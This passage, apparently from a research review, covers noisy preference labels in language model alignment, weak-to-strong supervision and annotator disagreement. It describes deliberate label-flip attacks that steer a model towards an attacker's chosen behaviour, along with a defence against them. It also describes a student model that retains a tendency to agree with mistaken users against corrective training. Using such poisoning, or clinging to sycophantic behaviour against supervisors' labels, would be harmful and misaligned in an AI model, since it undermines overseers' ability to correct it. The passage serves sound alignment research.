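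The paper's examples suggest that some hard pairs are mislabeled and others are correctly labeled but difficult. In one of the very hardest pairs, the prompt asked only for punctuation, and the "chosen" response added a long description of the Pacific coast. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but required difficult arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

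Dropping such pairs can weaken some of a model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop both to the missing mathematics pairs and to the model often giving the right answer in the wrong format. The other three models also scored one to six points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

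Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got mixed results when they ran Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method favours. With a version of the same model that had already been trained further to follow instructions, the win rate fell from 20.3% to 1.1%. A drop that large may be due to unsuitable settings rather than the method.

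### Other uses for hard pairs

Hard pairs may be more useful with a different loss. DPO can lower the probability of both responses when a pair is a near-tie. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clearer pairs, then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses from 7,387 near-ties. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4%, but on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

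Ordinary fine-tuning is probably safer for near-ties because it doesn't push the model away from the rejected response. If both responses are good and the annotator picked the slightly worse one, the model still learns from a good answer. But fine-tuning worked only for the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues treated half the dataset as near-ties, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, including pairs where the gap is negative. The scores come from a model already trained on preferences. On UltraFeedback, training on the selected pairs gave a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 16.8% for training on all pairs. Training on the selected pairs also did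 better on the other three datasets they tried.

Both papers used UltraFeedback, so the data alone can't explain why their advice conflicts. They trained different models and, more importantly, measured difficulty with different models. A pair that is hard for a model trained on half of UltraFeedback may be easy for one with more preference training. Qi and colleagues compare the two methods directly, but they train Selective DPO on only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues used 50% on this dataset.

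### Correcting for flipped preferences

Another approach keeps every pair and corrects the loss for the expected number of errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label is flipped at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - \varepsilon\, L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

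The first $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log p$, and the second is the loss with the two responses swapped, $-\log(1-p)$. Differentiating shows that the pull on the score gap is

$$1 - p + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is the ordinary pull plus a constant. With 10% noise, the constant is 0.125. The pull of an easy pair with $p = 0.95$ more than triples, from 0.05 to 0.175, while that of a hard pair with $p = 0.05$ rises only from 0.95 to 1.075. Easy pairs gain relative influence, but no pair loses any of its pull.

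On average, the constant exactly offsets the flipped labels. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs are flipped, the correct and flipped labels together push the model towards the true preference as strongly as clean labels would. The correction also amplifies random variation, and the paper's error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at 10% noise and 5 at 40%.

Real labeling errors are probably more common on some preference pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested methods on labels flipped with a probability that depended on the pair. As flips became more common, plain DPO deteriorated fastest and robust DPO held up moderately well. The paper's own method, which estimates a flip probability for each pair, did best.

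*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who deliberately flip up to $K$ labels to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. If the model gives the original label probability $p$, flipping it changes the pair's gradient weight from $1-p$ in one direction to $p$ in the other, a total change of 1. In the simplified models the paper analyses, a flip's effect on the gradient therefore doesn't depend on the model's current confidence. The proposed defence removes or down-weights the $K$ pairs with the highest impact. This also removes some correct pairs, and the paper's error bounds count the resulting error separately from the error caused by any remaining flips.

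### Why annotators disagree

All these corrections assume that a label can be wrong, and estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the 321,600 pairs. But nobody checked the flagged labels, so the 39% is closer to a count of hard pairs than of errors.

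People seldom reverse each other's judgements. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public compared the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie and the other had a preference.

Individual annotators differ more. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs and found that response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while factual mistakes and other errors played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste or unclear prompts, and little from careless annotation.

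The trained reward models preferred one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when training included every annotator's label instead of just the majority's. A reward model's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a dissenting annotator made a mistake. Predicting a range of rewards for each response, instead of a single number, made it easier to distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

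Forcing people to choose between responses can also create disagreement where they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge each response separately. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them.

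The 79% is weaker evidence of shared minority views than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues report that many reflect coherent local or cultural perspectives.

### Effects on minority views and safety

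Some methods treat any departure from the usual preference as an error. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that each pair has one true preference and that other answers come from influences such as cognitive errors and social biases. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, aims to correct the "negative influence" of minority preferences and bring the labels closer to the general public's preferences.

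Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and the reward model can't tell the annotators apart. Ordinary training settles at $p = 0.7$ for the short answer, a score gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If a filter drops every pair whose label the model gives a probability below 0.5, all the remaining labels favour short answers and the gap keeps growing. This is the same feedback loop that learned weights create, but here it removes sincere labels. Training a language model on these rewards would strongly discourage it from ever giving the detailed answers that 30% of people want.

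*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the filter. To train a reward model for a particular minority, it keeps the pairs where a general reward model disagrees with that minority's labels and drops the pairs where the two agree. This makes sense when developers know whose labels they are using, but in a dataset not sorted by group, the same rule would also keep mislabeled pairs.

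No study seems to have measured how dropping hard pairs affects minority preferences. Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback for their main results, but it can't answer this because language models rated its responses, so it contains no human minority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closer. It tests how a model's behaviour depends on who rates the responses and how developers combine conflicting ratings, but it doesn't test filtering by loss.

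Qi and colleagues trained reward models on 10% of each of four datasets and measured their accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test. With pairs chosen by Selective DPO, which leaves out the hard ones, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.4 points lower than with the full data on three datasets and 1.3 points higher on the fourth. Some of the loss may come from having less data, since a random 10% did worse than Selective DPO's pairs on all four. With the hardest 10%, accuracy was 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than with the full data on every dataset. Hard pairs therefore seem to contain useful information about safety, although choosing them reduced accuracy on reasoning, in one case from 83.5% to 61.4%. Pang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which filtering out difficult pairs worsened DPO's results on tests of trustworthiness.

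Annotators also disagree about safety. In the first of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, safety concerns contributed to 16% of the sampled disagreements, and 20% were about which of two refusals was better. A filter that removes contested pairs would probably remove many of these pairs.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a different reason to doubt labels. They expect future AI systems to do work too complex for people to judge reliably, so that human labels will come from the less capable side. As a stand-in, they had small language models supervise larger ones:

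1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show the best it could do.

They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{small model's accuracy}}{\text{best accuracy} - \text{small model's accuracy}}$$

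If the small model scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the other two. A student that only imitated the small model would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

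CE is cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question, and $f_w$ is the small model's probability of "yes". $\hat f$ is $f$ rounded to 1 or 0. The rounding threshold varies so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits tasks with balanced answers but is hard to extend to free text.

The loss trains the student towards the target $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$. If the student's prediction $f$ were not rounded to $\hat f$, the pull would be just $(1-\alpha)(f_w - f)$, which is ordinary training with smaller steps. Rounding changes this by pushing the student to become more certain of answers it already leans towards.

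For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. At 0.75, if the student's answer rounds to "yes" and the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0, the target is 0.75, so the student is still trained to favour "yes". Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, after about 13% of training, even a fully confident weak label can't make the target favour the opposite of the student's rounded answer. The student therefore has to learn the task from the weak labels mostly before then, though labels on other examples can still change its answer later.

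With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% over 22 language tasks. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Trusting doubtful labels less didn't have the same effect. Generalised cross-entropy brought no improvement, and discarding the labels the supervisor was less sure of helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy.

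Results were much weaker on the task closest to preference training, which was to predict which ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students trained in the ordinary way usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The most helpful change was to fine-tune the student first on the text of the responses, without preference labels, which raised that figure by about 10 to 20 points.

Later work has mostly extended the method or its theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about regression-type tasks, the student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. It also warns against training for too long on weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a successor that adjusts the balance between the supervisor's labels and the student's confidence during training.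 *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also starts from the confidence term. But it is hard to find a direct replication, on newer models, of the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, so evidence for the size of the benefit still comes mainly from the 2023 experiments.

### When the student should overrule its supervisor

The kind of errors a supervisor makes matters as much as their number. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers on science questions, using two sets of equally accurate labels. When the errors were random flips, the student did much better than its labels. When they came from a weaker classifier that the student could imitate perfectly, the student hardly improved on that classifier. The confidence term can still help with some errors that are easy to imitate, because it reduces the penalty for not copying them.

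In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because future models trained on huge amounts of human text may be very good at predicting human errors.

Siding with the student also makes sense only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree. Suppose a student is right 90% of the time, its supervisor is right 70% of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. The student is then right in 79% of disagreements. On a topic where the student has learned a common misconception and is right only 20% of the time, it is right in 10% of disagreements. The student may be equally confident on both kinds of topic, so its confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

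The student's earlier knowledge is an even worse guide when the labels are meant to change its behaviour. Suppose a student tends to agree with mistaken users, and its developers train it to choose between two replies with labels that favour polite correction. If the student gives the agreeable reply a probability of 0.9, the confidence term with $\alpha = 0.75$ sets a target of 0.75 for that reply, so the training target still favours agreement. The language tasks in the 2023 experiments had fixed right answers, and Burns and colleagues think their models had probably met many of them in pretraining, at least indirectly. Good results on such tasks are evidence that a strong model can keep what it knows under a weak supervisor, but they do not show that it can learn the behaviour its supervisor's labels favour when that conflicts with what it already does.
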